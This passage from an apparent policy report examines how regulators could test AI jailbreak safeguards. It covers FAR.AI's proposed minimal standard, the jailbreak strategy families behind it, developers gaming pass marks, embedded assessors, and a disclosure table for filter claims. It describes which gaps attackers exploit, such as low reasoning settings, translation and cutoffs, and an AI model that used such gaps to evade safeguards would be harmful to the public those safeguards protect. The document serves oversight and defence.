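Some of this secrecy is easy to defend. Details of a hacking benchmark could help attackers choose a model, and a developer that knew the exact threshold could tune its model to score just below it and avoid the review.

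Critics object to the secrecy and to who makes the decisions. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, written for Protect Democracy, Allen (2026) supports rigorous testing but argues that the executive branch now chooses which companies can release their products, without oversight from Congress. That is a strong claim to make about a voluntary framework, although a company might find it hard to refuse. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) reports that open-source developers were largely left out of a preview. Large companies that know the rules can prepare for them, which gives them an advantage over smaller companies that have to guess.

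The Federation of American Scientists focuses on the director of the National Security Agency, who both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the evaluation standards. These centers already have secure facilities and do not depend on developers' money. The benchmark would stay secret, but someone outside the agency could look for mistakes.

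NIST's practice suggests that the government could publish more about the tests, such as who runs them, how many tasks they include, how testers score them and how a developer can contest a result, while keeping the tasks and the threshold secret. Seven pages could hardly hold a full set of test tasks, though they may describe classified methods. NIST published a draft guide to designing AI evaluations in August 2026 and invited public comments, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

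### FAR.AI's Minimal Standard as a pass mark

FAR.AI, the nonprofit behind the jailbreak leaderboard, has proposed a public pass mark called the Minimal Standard for Safeguards. Under it, developers should use reasonable, state-of-the-art protections so that no known or easily discovered jailbreak from a defined collection can reliably get help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. The collection consists of 23 basic strategies, 21 additions such as invented personas, 17 ways to transform the text or turn it into other media, six follow-up messages, and rules for combining them.

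Timm and colleagues see a failure as much stronger evidence than a pass. Several companies already use defenses that stop these attacks, so a system that fails lacks protection its developer could have added. A system that passes may still be vulnerable to attacks outside the standard's collection, which excludes attacks that adapt to the model's answers. A regulator could therefore treat a failure as a reason to reject a system, but not treat a pass as sufficient reason to approve one.

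To make the standard enforceable, a regulator would have to replace words such as "reasonable" and "reliably" with numbers. FAR.AI's leaderboard, for example, sets the cutoff for a universal jailbreak at 75% of a domain's requests, so a jailbreak that works on 70% does not count, although it would be nearly as useful to an attacker. A regulator would also have to add a limit on false positives, because a service that refused every question about chemistry would pass the chemistry part of the test.

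A test result can also depend on how long the model reasons before it answers, which many AI systems let customers choose. More reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak. FAR.AI tested most of the models at or near their highest setting and screened Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at a medium one. A failure at a high setting is especially convincing evidence of a weakness, but an attacker can choose the lowest setting, so an official test should include it.

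### Building to the pass mark

If a regulator sets a pass mark, some developers will aim for it instead of for safety. Suppose the regulator tests filters on 500 harmful requests each and passes those that miss no more than 25, or 5%. A filter with a true miss rate of 6% should fail, but it has about a 20% chance of passing by luck. If the developer can take the test three times, with new requests each time, the chance of at least one pass rises to about 49%.

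The FIDO Alliance guards against lucky passes by applying its error limits to the upper end of an 80% confidence interval instead of to the measured rate. If the interval leaves 10% on either side, the filter in the example could miss no more than 18 of the 500 requests, and a filter with a true miss rate of 6% would have about a 1% chance of passing. Building to the pass mark is useful in this case because vendors have to aim well below the limits, which gives their products a margin of safety.

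Statistics can't prevent a developer from neglecting whatever the test leaves out. Timm and colleagues point out that developers could use FAR.AI's method to generate millions of practice attacks. Training a filter on these attacks should make it better at stopping common jailbreaks, which is part of the purpose. But the training could also make the filter worse at stopping other attacks, as happened with the MTK detector.

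The regulator can reduce this risk by keeping some families of attack secret and replacing them regularly. It should also publish each filter's error rates instead of only a pass or fail, so that a company whose filter barely passes has a reason to keep improving it. These measures take money and skilled staff every year, whereas NIST can use a good set of fingerprints for much longer.

A pass mark makes the most sense where failure is clearly unacceptable and the test is hard to game. A regulator could require, for example, that common, published jailbreaks not work on bioweapon questions. Failure there is clearly unacceptable, though companies could game the test to some extent. The requirement is still justified as a minimum, provided the regulator doesn't let companies advertise a pass as proof of security.

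### Assessors inside the company

GovAI, a research institute, has proposed embedded assessments as an alternative to external testing. Embedded assessors work inside the company, with access to its staff and systems, instead of only sending prompts to a finished product.

Embedded assessors could catch failures that no set of test prompts would reveal. Anthropic's classifiers were off for contractors' exchanges for 11 months, and a tester with an ordinary customer account would have found them working normally. An embedded assessor with access to the settings could have compared the list of active filters with the list of account types. Assessors could also count false positives in real traffic and see test results that the company chose not to publish.

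Embedding assessors in a company has disadvantages too. Assessors who spend months with the company's engineers may come to share their view of what is reasonable, or hope to work for the company later. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how long its resident inspectors can stay at one plant for a similar reason. Assessors at different companies may also look at different things, which makes their findings hard to compare, and confidentiality rules could stop them from publishing their most important findings.

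Embedded assessment therefore works better as an addition to outside testing than as a replacement. Outside testers can send the same new attacks to every company and publish comparable results, while embedded assessors confirm that each company tested the filter it actually runs. Embedded assessors need regular access to do this, but they may not need to be stationed at the company permanently.

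### "Our filter blocks 99% of bioweapon requests"

A developer could truthfully make this claim to a regulator about a filter that nobody should rely on. For example, the developer's own staff might have written 100 blunt requests, and the filter might have blocked 99 of them at a threshold that also blocks a third of all biology questions. The table lists what the developer would need to tell the regulator, with invented answers.

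| What to state | Why it matters | An adequate answer |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a bioweapon request | a narrow definition can leave out the hard cases | the written policy, and results for 60 further requests on which experts disagreed |
| Number of requests and misses | small tests are uncertain | 10 misses in 1,000 separately written requests |
| Where the requests came from | the developer may have trained on them | outside biologists wrote them after the developer froze the filter |
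| Disguised requests | attackers rarely ask plainly | the filter blocked 91% across 12 kinds of jailbreak, and 64% of the worst kind |
| How hard people tried to break it | one universal jailbreak can defeat the filter | four experienced testers found none in 300 hours, a limit set in advance |
| False positives at the same threshold | a filter that blocks everything scores 100% | 30 of 60,000 ordinary conversations, and 30 of 1,000 questions from working biologists |
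| What counts as a block | a partial answer may still help an attacker | any useful detail counted as a miss, and people checked 600 of the judge model's verdicts |
| Languages | attackers can translate | 99% in English, and 93% in the worst of ten languages |
| Filter or whole service | the model may refuse what the filter misses | 99% for the filter alone, and 99.6% for the service |
| Version and coverage | customers may have a different filter, or none | version 4.2, active since March 3 on all accounts except 200 approved laboratories |
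| Who controlled the test | each part gives the developer a chance to improve the result | who chose the data, ran the system, scored it, published the results and paid |
| Other results | the developer may have picked the best of many | the evaluator tested two versions, and the first blocked 97% |
| Expiry date | filters and attacks change | six months, or sooner after a change that requires a retest |

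These answers make the claim much narrower. The filter blocks 99% of plain requests in English but lets through 36% of the worst kind of jailbreak. A regulator worried about determined attackers should pay more attention to the 36%.

The regulator can also use the counts to judge how certain the 99% is. With 10 misses in 1,000 independent requests, it can be 95% confident that the true miss rate is below about 1.7%. With one miss in 100, the limit would be about 4.7%. Even if the true miss rate were exactly 1%, more than 1% of attackers could succeed, since they can keep trying new versions of a request.

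Some omissions are worse than others. Without the false positive rate or the source of the requests, the regulator can't interpret the 99% figure and should set it aside. If the developer tested only in English, the claim may still be good evidence of how the filter performs in English. A missing version number is easy to correct if the developer kept records, but until then the claim may describe a different version of the filter from the one customers use.

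The regulator can check many of the answers by commissioning a small test with new prompts. Coverage and unpublished results are harder to check from outside, so it would have to inspect the company's records or send in an assessor. It should also ask for the date of each test, since under FTC guidance a company needs proof before it makes a claim. If a senior executive then signs the completed list, the company can be held to each specific statement in it, and in California a materially false one could bring a penalty.
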